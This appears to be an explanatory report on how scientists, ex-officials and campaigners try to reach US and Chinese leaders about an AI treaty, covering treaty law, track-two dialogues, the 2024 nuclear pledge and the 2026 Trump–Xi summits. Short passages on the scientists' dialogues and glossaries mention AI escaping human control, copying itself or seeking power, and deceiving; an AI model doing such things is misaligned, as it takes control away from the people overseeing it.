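# Reaching US and Chinese leaders on an AI treaty: channels, obstacles and precedents

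## Who could agree an AI treaty, and how outsiders reach them

An AI treaty between the United States and China would be a written agreement, binding under international law, that limits or supervises how the two countries build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. No such treaty exists. The closest agreement is the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which deals mostly with human rights and lets its members exempt national security. China has not signed it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports the positions Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at their third meeting of the year.

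Scientists, former officials, company executives, campaigners and sometimes priests have tried to close that gap from outside government. Their predecessors, starting with physicists in 1944, tried to do the same for nuclear weapons. None of them can sign an agreement, but they can put an idea, a draft or a warning in front of somebody who can. To do that well, they need to know what the two presidents can sign, whom the presidents listen to, and which contacts the law allows.

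### What the two presidents could sign

In international law, a treaty is any written agreement that binds states, whatever its title. American constitutional law uses the word more narrowly, for an agreement that the president submits to the Senate after negotiators have signed it. The Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings, and then the full Senate votes. Two thirds of the senators present must approve, which means 67 if all 100 attend. The Senate can attach conditions to its approval. The president, not the Senate, then ratifies the treaty.

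The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty fell well short of that threshold in 1999, when only 48 senators voted for it, three years after President Clinton signed it. The New Arab's *Trump promotes Stephen Miller to chief of staff, replacing Susie Wiles* reports that Trump now has to prepare for a Democratic-led House and Senate after the November 2026 midterm elections. Neither party has close to 67 seats, so an AI treaty would need votes from many senators in both.

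An executive agreement binds the United States under international law just as a treaty does, but it doesn't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The president can rely on his own constitutional powers or have Congress approve the agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 with Nixon's interim agreement on Soviet and American missiles. For AI, this route has at least two problems. First, the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars the president from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its armaments unless he uses the treaty process or gets legislation, and it is unclear whether a frontier model counts as an armament. Second, private companies build the American models, so a president who promised Beijing a ceiling on training runs (the long computations that produce a model) would probably need a new law, or a broad reading of an existing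 one, to make the companies comply.

A political commitment, which ranks below both, is a promise by leaders or governments that has no legal force. It needs no legislative vote and can be ready in an afternoon. The Shenzhen meeting may have produced one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and to rule out autonomous AI for major military actions. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported, more loosely, that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints both accounts, and the military pledge appears only in Bessent's. Each is a readout, one government's own version of a meeting. Neither quotes a joint text, and without one it can be hard to establish what the parties to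 a political commitment promised.

An agreement's legal form does not reliably predict how long it will last. Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a political commitment, by his own decision in 2018. George W. Bush also decided on his own to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although the Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2. The extra value of a Senate treaty probably comes more from the approval process than from any barrier to withdrawal. Hearings oblige the agencies to explain how each side would check that the other is complying, and a large vote from both parties makes a later exit more embarrassing.

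In China, the Constitution and a 1990 law on treaty procedure give the power to decide on ratification to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of roughly 170 members that acts for the legislature between its annual sessions. A ministry negotiates the treaty, the State Council (the cabinet) submits the text, the committee decides by simple majority, and Xi, as state president, issues the ratification. This process is required for political treaties and for agreements that conflict with Chinese statutes. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself. Ratification isn't always easy, although foreign observers generally treat the committee's vote as a formality once the party leadership has made up its mind. China also signed the test-ban treaty in 1996 and has still not ratified it, and there was no lost vote like the one in Washington from which outsiders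 could learn who objected.

### Official talks, unofficial talks and back channels

Diplomats classify contacts by who takes part, and track one means official talks between governments. Only track one can produce a signed agreement, but officials find it hard to explore ideas there because the other side may treat a tentative suggestion as a concession. Disputes over other issues also come up in these talks. American officials insist that export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips to China, are not up for negotiation, but Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times, in *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), that Chinese officials "will certainly bring them up".

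In track two dialogues, experts, scholars or former officials meet without speaking for their governments. They can build trust, work out technical questions and produce drafts that officials later use, but they cannot commit anyone. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organise such meetings, recommends that participants treat them as joint inquiry and avoid anything like bargaining. It also notes that people from Chinese institutions tend to be closer to their government than American participants are to theirs, which may limit what they can say and affects how others should interpret it. Soviet scientists were in a similar position at the Pugwash conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear weapons. This closeness may help someone hoping to reach Beijing, since a remark to a well-placed professor has a fair chance of reaching senior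 officials. The best-known examples on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists, and the meetings that the Brookings Institution runs with Tsinghua University.

Track 1.5 talks bring outsiders together with serving officials who attend in a private capacity. The officials hear the outsiders directly and, because they attend privately, can float ideas and later disown them, but nothing they say there counts as policy. The US-China Political Dialogue, held in Beijing on 12 November 2026, appears to be an example, though the published accounts do not say in what capacity the officials attended. News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) lists American party, strategic and business figures, and participants from Chinese government agencies, think tanks and universities. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat and a member of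 the Politburo, received the Americans the next day, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets U.S. representatives attending political dialogue* (2026). A mixed group of this kind can evidently get a meeting with a Politburo member, though neither account mentions AI.

A back channel is a confidential route for messages between leaders that bypasses their ordinary diplomatic services. Henry Kissinger arranged his secret 1971 trip to Beijing through Pakistan's president. Leaders can use a back channel to settle in weeks what ministries would argue over for years, but they must work out the technical details elsewhere and win the support of the agencies that have to carry out the agreement. Because back channels are confidential, it is hard to know whether one exists on AI.

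### Washington in December 2026

Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks, partly because they grew out of trade talks he already handled with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China's commerce ministry said the first AI session was held within the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Greer met their Chinese counterparts in New York in September, days before the summit at which Trump and Xi agreed on an official AI dialogue and an AI incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious accidents. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

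Bessent spent months pushing for a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips remotely, and he got it hours before leaving for Shenzhen, according to the Los Angeles Times. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Greer supported him, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees chip policy, wanted a milder measure. Trump described the disagreement to reporters as "two different views" and declined to call either wrong. Anyone who approaches Bessent about a treaty will therefore be dealing with someone who wants both safety talks and tighter controls, and who needed months to persuade Trump on a question that was clearly within the government's power.

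Rubio is also national security adviser, according to The Daily Beast's *Rubio Awkwardly Cornered on Trump Ignoring His Warning on Sex-Mad CEO*, so he runs the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for coordinating foreign and defence policy. They helped to lead the American delegation at the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. In the autumn of 2026 Treasury had the lead, and any large role the council had was not public. Rubio still matters because he keeps his disagreements with Trump private and has built close ties with Bessent and Stephen Miller, according to Hindustan Times' *Rubio Navigates Nvidia Scandal as Both China Hawk and Trump Loyalist*.

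Stephen Miller replaced Susie Wiles as White House chief of staff on 9 November, according to Trump's announcement (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). A chief of staff usually has a large say over which people and papers reach the president. Outsiders who had spent the year building ties with Wiles had to start again with Miller, who became known for his work on immigration.

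Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has the title that sounds most relevant. In October Trump chose him to head a "Super Intelligence Force", "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI in general. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer by background and has never worked in technology. The other members named in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. The force reports to the president and the chief of staff. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Trump asks it to coordinate federal work on AI and keep America in the lead. The post includes no mandate to negotiate with anyone, but it does instruct the force to deal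 with public interest groups and religious organisations, which gives outsiders an official way to reach it. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement.

These officials work alongside advisers with less formal power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, stepped down as AI czar in March 2026 but still co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. Sriram Krishnan, another former investor, was senior policy adviser for AI in November 2025, when *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) quoted him on the aim of having American models and hardware used worldwide. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also advised Trump and attended the Beijing and Washington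 summits. All three have backgrounds in the industry that a treaty would restrain.

A warning that reaches Trump may not lead him to act. In the spring Rubio, who sees the president constantly, commissioned a classified memo on intelligence concerns about Huang. Other officials saw no clear evidence of wrongdoing, and Trump publicly played the matter down. An outsider without Rubio's access would find it much harder to persuade him.

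### Beijing, as far as anyone can see

Xi decides, as general secretary of the Communist Party, chairman of the military commission and state president. The party ranks above the ministries. Wang Yi's standing comes from his seat on the Politburo and from running the office of the party's Central Commission for Foreign Affairs, which sets the policy that the foreign ministry carries out. The party's International Department, led by Liu Haixing, deals with foreign political parties and other visitors. Liu spoke at the November dialogue, and a private American delegation may find his department easier to reach than the foreign ministry.

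In public, China's economic negotiators handle AI. Vice Premier He Lifeng is Bessent's counterpart. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the top trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, sat beside him in New York. Other Chinese bodies have the technical knowledge. The Cyberspace Administration of China supervises the assessments that chatbots must pass before release, so it has routine practice in examining models, which American agencies mostly lack. The science ministry works under a party commission for science and technology, which was set up in 2023. The authorities publish little about the commission's meetings. In 2025 China created a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, a network of research bodies that foreign scientists can talk to without going through a ministry.

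Outsiders know little about how these bodies bargain with one another. In Geneva in 2024, the head of a foreign ministry department led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science, cyberspace, planning and industry authorities. By September 2026, He Lifeng had taken over the lead. It is unclear whether this happened because AI safety had become a higher priority, because it suited the trade calendar, or because officials wanted to keep the subject close to export controls. Reporters learned from leaks in Washington that Lutnick opposed Bessent, but no comparable leaks come out of Beijing. Chinese officials would not tell the Los Angeles Times whether they expected progress in the November talks.

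China's public statements also need careful reading. In September the foreign ministry dismissed American technology leaders' calls to slow AI development as "fear-mongering". In November Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These positions are compatible if Beijing wants talks about accidents but suspects that a slowdown would preserve an American lead, though this is an inference. The military's view would matter a great deal in any binding agreement, but it is even harder to find.

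### Ways in, and the laws that limit them

The most direct route in Washington is a short memo that an adviser can take into the Oval Office. The adviser has to want to take it, so campaigners first look for a private introduction through a donor, an executive or a friend. Clayton, for example, is reportedly a golfing companion of the president. Clergy can also make introductions where an official shares their faith, and they are harder to dismiss as lobbyists for one company or party.

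Open letters and press coverage can show a president that a worry is widespread, or that it might hurt him politically, without anyone having to get past the chief of staff. A think-tank report works more slowly and helps staff answer the objection that an agreement could never be checked. Members of Congress can hold hearings, pass laws and raise a matter with the White House, though they cannot negotiate for the United States. DiMolfetta and Robles (2026) report in *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* that James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called in November for a lasting AI dialogue with China, arguing that Beijing does not want rogue AI agents in its water systems either.

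Most of these channels have no Chinese equivalent. The legislature has no opposition party to take up a cause, and a foreign letter in the press is more likely to annoy officials than to persuade them. Foreigners usually work through a Chinese partner, often a university or a think tank backed by a ministry. The partner's staff write internal reports for officials, and the foreigners rarely learn whether anyone read them.

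The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, for an American citizen to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American policy. Prosecutors have obtained two indictments under it, in 1803 and 1852, but no convictions. A scientist who explains to Chinese officials how inspectors might count chips runs little legal risk in practice, though offering Beijing terms would come closer to what the Act describes. Political backlash is more likely than prosecution. Guest and colleagues warn that officials may see a dialogue as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy and react against the participants. They suggest inviting people from other countries and meeting somewhere fairly neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland.

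Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, a person who does political or publicity work inside the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal must register with the Justice Department. The principal can be a foreign university or institute as well as a government. An American who lobbies the White House for a treaty on his own initiative need not register, but he may have to if a Chinese institute asked him to do it. The act exempts purely academic and scientific work, but not political activity, which includes campaigning for a treaty. In February 2025 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to reserve criminal charges for conduct that resembles traditional espionage, which lowered the risk of prosecution but did not change the duty to register.

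China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations, in force since 2017, is stricter. A foreign group must either register an office with the police, sponsored by an approved Chinese body, or have a Chinese partner file for each temporary activity. The law forbids political activity without defining it. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or scientific institutes fall under separate rules, which helps explain why universities host so many AI dialogues. Those rules don't cover a campaign group that wants to press Chinese officials for a treaty, and its Chinese partner would face more risk than the foreigners.

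## Unofficial US–China dialogues and the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese experts had already discussed that principle privately in a track-two dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began in 2019. Some people involved in the dialogue believe their work led to the pledge. If they are right, the pledge is probably the best example so far of outsiders getting the two governments to agree on something about AI.

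### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at its annual World Peace Forum. People from Brookings then asked Fu Ying, the centre's chair and a former vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security, and the first round took place that October. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account at a public Brookings event in January 2025, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Xiao and Zhu (2024) credit Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, with starting the project.

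Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, said at the same event that he and his colleagues were worried about an arms race. AI was improving quickly, and the two governments distrusted each other and had almost no contact on the subject, so each might build military AI out of fear of what the other was building. He believed that the useful norms on nuclear weapons had started between two powers and then spread, and he hoped that norms on AI would develop the same way.

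The Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest funded the talks. The teams met in neutral countries, according to the April 2024 Brookings article *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, and online during the pandemic. They held about two rounds a year, reaching eleven by January 2025. Colin Kahl, who had been Biden's under secretary of defense for policy, led the American team in the later rounds. The team also included Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and two former White House officials, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman. The Chinese team consisted of university scholars, think-tank researchers and two retired senior colonels who had worked at the army's National Defense University.

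The organisers published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each team circulated memos, and Meserole thought those on how AI systems fail were the most useful. A military that believes its rival is unaware of the technology's weaknesses will expect the rival to deploy it carelessly, and may cut corners itself to keep up. After reading each other's memos, neither team could honestly tell people at home that the other country's experts did not understand the danger.

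Schneider wrote scenarios about accidents, such as an AI-enabled weapon causing an escalation nobody wanted, and deliberately did not say which country the weapon belonged to. The Chinese team also contributed scenarios, and differences between the two teams' proposals showed what each feared most. When they met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. Schneider had wondered whether the group was ready for an early scenario about AI and nuclear weapons, but the participants managed to discuss it. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist from Shanghai, recalled that almost everyone in these sessions kept returning to the need for human control.

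The main published product is a pair of glossaries. By early 2024 CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the teams had reached a joint interpretation of 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). Each team published its own definitions, without trying to merge them, so that readers could compare them. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) appeared on 30 August 2024 and draws on government documents where it can, though none of its definitions is official. "Meaningful human control", for example, requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the action is lawful, and that the weapon's design and testing, together with their training, give them effective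 control over it. The Chinese counterpart is Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Xiao and Zhu report that the teams still could not agree on how to distinguish an autonomous system from an intelligent one, which would be a serious problem for anyone drafting limits on either.

Brookings reported that by April 2024 both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight. They also agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

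### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The two governments began talking about AI four years after the experts did. Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, California, and agreed to set up official talks. Days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command and control, but China was not yet willing to commit itself, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*.

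The official talks consisted of one meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments sent mid-level officials and neither sought a substantive outcome, according to Harjani's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024). The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side mainly wanted the United States to lift its export controls. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Hass called the effort "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, since the two delegations had arrived with different ideas of the agenda. In August 2024, Wang Yi and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, agreed to hold a second round at an appropriate time (Peng, *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*, 2024), but it never took place.

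At their 2024 meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Chinese government's summary made the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Lima pledge is therefore better documented than the military understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

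The pledge is still a limited commitment. It was not a formal agreement, and neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's. The two governments did negotiate the timing and context of the announcement, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The pledge also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep to it and still order a launch because an AI system misread radar data as showing incoming missiles. In Tsinghua CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), Chinese scholars discussed the danger of putting AI into early-warning systems, but the Lima wording does not address it.

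### Did the dialogue lead to the pledge?

At the January 2025 event, Kahl said the track-two talks had brought to light an agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and that he and his colleagues were proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle. His account places the agreement before the endorsement, but he did not say that officials had taken the idea from the dialogue. Forrest, the funder, went further and said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

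The glossary is unlikely to have influenced the pledge, because it appeared only eleven weeks before Lima and none of its American entries deals with the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The private discussions are more likely to have done so, because they had gone on for years and the organisers had set up ways to keep government informed about them. Both institutes invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, according to Xiao and Zhu. But at the January event, neither Kahl nor Xiao named an official who had acted on those reports.

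The American government did not need the dialogue to give it the idea. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, a broader promise than the one in Lima. Britain and France took a similar position that year. Kahl headed the Pentagon's policy office at the time, so he may have brought the principle from government into the dialogue rather than the reverse. In June 2023, five months before Woodside and seventeen before Lima, Sullivan said publicly that the administration would seek a global accord to keep a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

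Beijing accepted the pledge in November 2024 after declining it a year earlier and, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024), reportedly resisting it for months. The dialogue could have helped change its position. A Chinese official who suspected an American trap could have learned from Chinese scholars that the Americans had been making the same argument in private since before it was White House policy. But simpler explanations fit just as well. American officials kept asking, Biden was about to leave office, and the pledge required very little of China. Sullivan acknowledges in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it may sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit".

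Retired American officials, including Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, have met Chinese counterparts in another track-two series that took up AI in about 2018. One of the Americans, a former senior official who asked for anonymity, said in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* that AI probably would not have been among the presidents' seven agreed results at Woodside without track-two talks, because the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders.

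This group worked on weapons accidents. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm caused a weapon from "Blue-Land" to kill a pilot from "Green-Land". The participants soon saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible had already shown how it tested its weapons. They then drafted guidelines for testing weapons and investigating incidents. The American members briefed Pentagon officials before the group met in Thailand in May 2024 and planned to brief them again afterwards. This account comes from an anonymous participant, who has an obvious interest in presenting the work as important, but the mechanism is believable and the briefings are specific. The account also fits the Brookings case better than the stronger claim does. Unofficial talks plausibly made AI a subject that officials could raise with the two presidents, but there is much less reason to think they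 produced the nuclear pledge.

### The scientists' dialogues

Most participants in the talks described so far are security scholars and former officials. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together computer scientists, and have focused mainly on the most advanced AI in general rather than on weapons. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first meeting in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. FAR.AI, a research organisation, ran that meeting with a Berkeley research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum now organises the series. Its chief executive, Fynn Heide, co-wrote the guide for dialogue organisers by Guest and colleagues.

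Each meeting has ended in a joint statement. The first, IDAIS (2023), warned that future systems might escape human control altogether and called for an international process to coordinate work on advanced AI. The March 2024 statement from Beijing proposed more specific red lines, for instance that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or act to increase its own power unduly. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed it along with Bengio, Russell and Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

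Later in 2024 the group met at the Berggruen Institute's house in Venice and called AI safety a global public good. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels recalled the 1955 appeal by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell that led to the Pugwash conferences. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

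The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, turned to the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. The scientists warned that within a year people with little technical ability would be able to carry out some kinds of cyberattack that had previously required a state, and that biological misuse would soon follow. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration. Preventing such misuse is easier for governments to agree on than the red lines of 2024, because a government can keep dangerous tools away from terrorists without accepting any limit on its own research.

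The best evidence that the dialogues influenced Beijing is the makeup of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Signatures alone do not show that anyone there was persuaded. Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, all have prominent places in the association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls them policy entrepreneurs and traces the association to years of their work. Fu helped to found the Brookings dialogue and Yao the scientists' one, so people from both series joined a body that the Chinese authorities back. But Carnegie also stresses China's domestic priorities, and some Chinese scientists were worrying about AI safety in the late 2010s, before either series existed.

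The evidence from speeches is harder to interpret. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brought "unprecedented" risks and called for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. The newsletter ChinaTalk saw the influence of Yao and Xue in these remarks. It pointed out that they resembled a document with thresholds for catastrophic risk that the new association had handed out at the Paris AI summit two months earlier. Yao and Xue may have had some influence, but a shared phrase does not show who took it from whom. According to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's message to the Politburo, Xinhua's is the fullest public account of the session, so outsiders know little about what else the members heard.

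Chinese leaders and Western safety researchers may also use similar words for different worries. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. One specialist in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech compared it with an essay published a day earlier in the party's main theoretical journal, and concluded that the party was leaning towards a broad meaning of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. Western safety researchers are usually worried about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A campaigner might therefore be wrong to take Xi's statement as an endorsement of that concern.

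### Getting through to Xi

Yao has the best-known connection to Xi of any Chinese scientist in these dialogues. He left a career in the United States for Tsinghua in 2004 and later gave up his American citizenship. In June 2024, Xi sent him a letter. Global Times calls it a reply, so Yao had evidently written first and his letter had reached Xi's office. In the passages quoted in South China Morning Post's *President Xi acclaims AI expert Andrew Yao*, Xi praises his teaching and research and encourages him to find better ways of training talented people. Some foreign observers took the letter as a sign that Xi sympathized with Yao's views on AI risk, but the quoted passages do not show that Xi has taken his advice on safety.

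Scientists can also speak to the leadership directly at Politburo study sessions, if the party chooses them as the expert lecturer. In April 2025 it chose Zheng Nanning, a computer vision expert at Xi'an Jiaotong University. For most other scientists, the realistic route is an advisory post or an internal report.

A few elderly foreigners have had access to Chinese leaders that no scientist could match. Xi received Henry Kissinger in Beijing in July 2023, when Kissinger was 100 and held no office, because of his diplomacy there in 1971. Kissinger was preoccupied with AI by then and had co-written a book about it. That October, he and the political scientist Graham Allison published an essay urging Biden and Xi to take up AI arms control. He may well have raised the subject with Xi in July, but the official Chinese account of their conversation was about relations between the two countries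 in general. The essay can't have been the source of the American position, because Sullivan had announced the administration's own plan four months earlier. A campaign can use access like Kissinger's for a while but can't create it, because it depends on one person's history. Kissinger died two weeks after the Woodside summit.

### Objections, and the organisers' replies

The Chinese participants are not independent of their state. Besides the retired officers, the list of team members that Tsinghua CISS published in 2024 includes a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that Western analysts link to the Ministry of State Security. The list ends with a few "important team members who prefer not to be identified". The participants do sometimes disagree with each other. At the January 2025 event, Lu argued that current technology would not lead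 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at thinking tasks in general, and Xiao answered that other Chinese scientists strongly believed it would. The Chinese panellists were more guarded about the army, and none of them replied when a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared. Schneider did reply, and pointed out that the United States had published its policies while participants in the dialogue were still waiting for China's.

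The organisers intend the talks to be close to government. Edelman argued in the podcast that unofficial talks let both governments test an idea while keeping "total deniability". That is a fair defence, but deniability also means that an American can leave a good meeting without knowing whether a Chinese colleague's agreement reflected a personal view, an instruction or politeness.

A second worry is that the talks leak sensitive knowledge. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates two dangers. Participants might spread information that helps someone build more dangerous systems, or reveal how capable their own country's systems are. The brief recommends subjects that carry little risk of either, such as lessons from regulation, red lines, how accidents could happen, and safety methods that do little to make a system more powerful. The Brookings glossary,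 which relies heavily on public documents, falls well within those limits. The anonymous official in the Thailand group assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting intelligence, and did not mind. "We actually want to impart information," the official told DefenseScoop. That is a good answer for information about preventing accidents, but it doesn't fully cover the group's own work on testing, because tests that make a weapon less likely to hit the wrong target also make it a better weapon.

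Hass said in the Brookings podcast that he had met people inside and outside government who suspect that talking replaces doing. Edelman replied that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and depend on outsiders for ideas that they can then use or ignore. Hass added that progress in the dialogue had been uneven, with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden steps forward. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is more pessimistic, attributing Beijing's distrust of arms control partly to China never having been through a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. If that is right, expert discussion cannot give Beijing the motive for arms control that it lacks.

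The experts kept working while the governments did not meet. In Munich in February 2025, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams exchanged 20 terms about AI risk and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American glossary now has an entry for "loss of control" that covers AI systems capable of deception, self-improvement and self-replication, so a dialogue that began with autonomous weapons has moved towards the scientists' concerns.

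In October 2025 a third group met in Beijing, after seven earlier rounds of talks on the digital economy. It recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure, and that leading laboratories and safety experts hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control of AI. The group also noted a vocabulary problem, since the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. It wrote in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) that track-two talks were often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange".

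That defends the talks but also shows how little they had moved the governments, which went more than two years without an official conversation on AI. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks. In September, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) advised them to begin with misuse by criminals and terrorists and to name emergency contact points for AI accidents. Later that month, the presidents agreed on an AI incident channel. The channel closely resembles Xiao's proposal, but officials had been preparing the summit for months and may have reached the idea on their own.

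Xiao also wrote that the main obstacles were now "less technical than political". She said Chinese and American researchers were finding it harder to meet, and that some feared taking part would prevent them from travelling in future or harm their employers. She asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before official talks. Bessent's chip rule in November came immediately before such talks.

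## The Trump–Xi summits of 2026 and the Super Intelligence Dialogue

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Over those six months they revived the official AI talks that had lapsed after one session in Geneva in 2024, and they agreed to set up the AI incident channel. Neither agreed to limit the models his own country builds. The officials who run the AI talks also negotiate tariffs, so an outsider who wants a treaty has to get the idea into a process that also covers farm exports and chips.

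### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the trip said that the two countries should build a relationship of "strategic stability" and that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang Yi said this idea would guide relations for the next three years and beyond, which covers the rest of Trump's term.

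On AI, the presidents agreed only that their governments should talk. Bessent told CNBC during the visit that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He mentioned neither a protocol nor non-state actors. Brookings considered the decision to hold talks a significant but little-noticed result of the summit.

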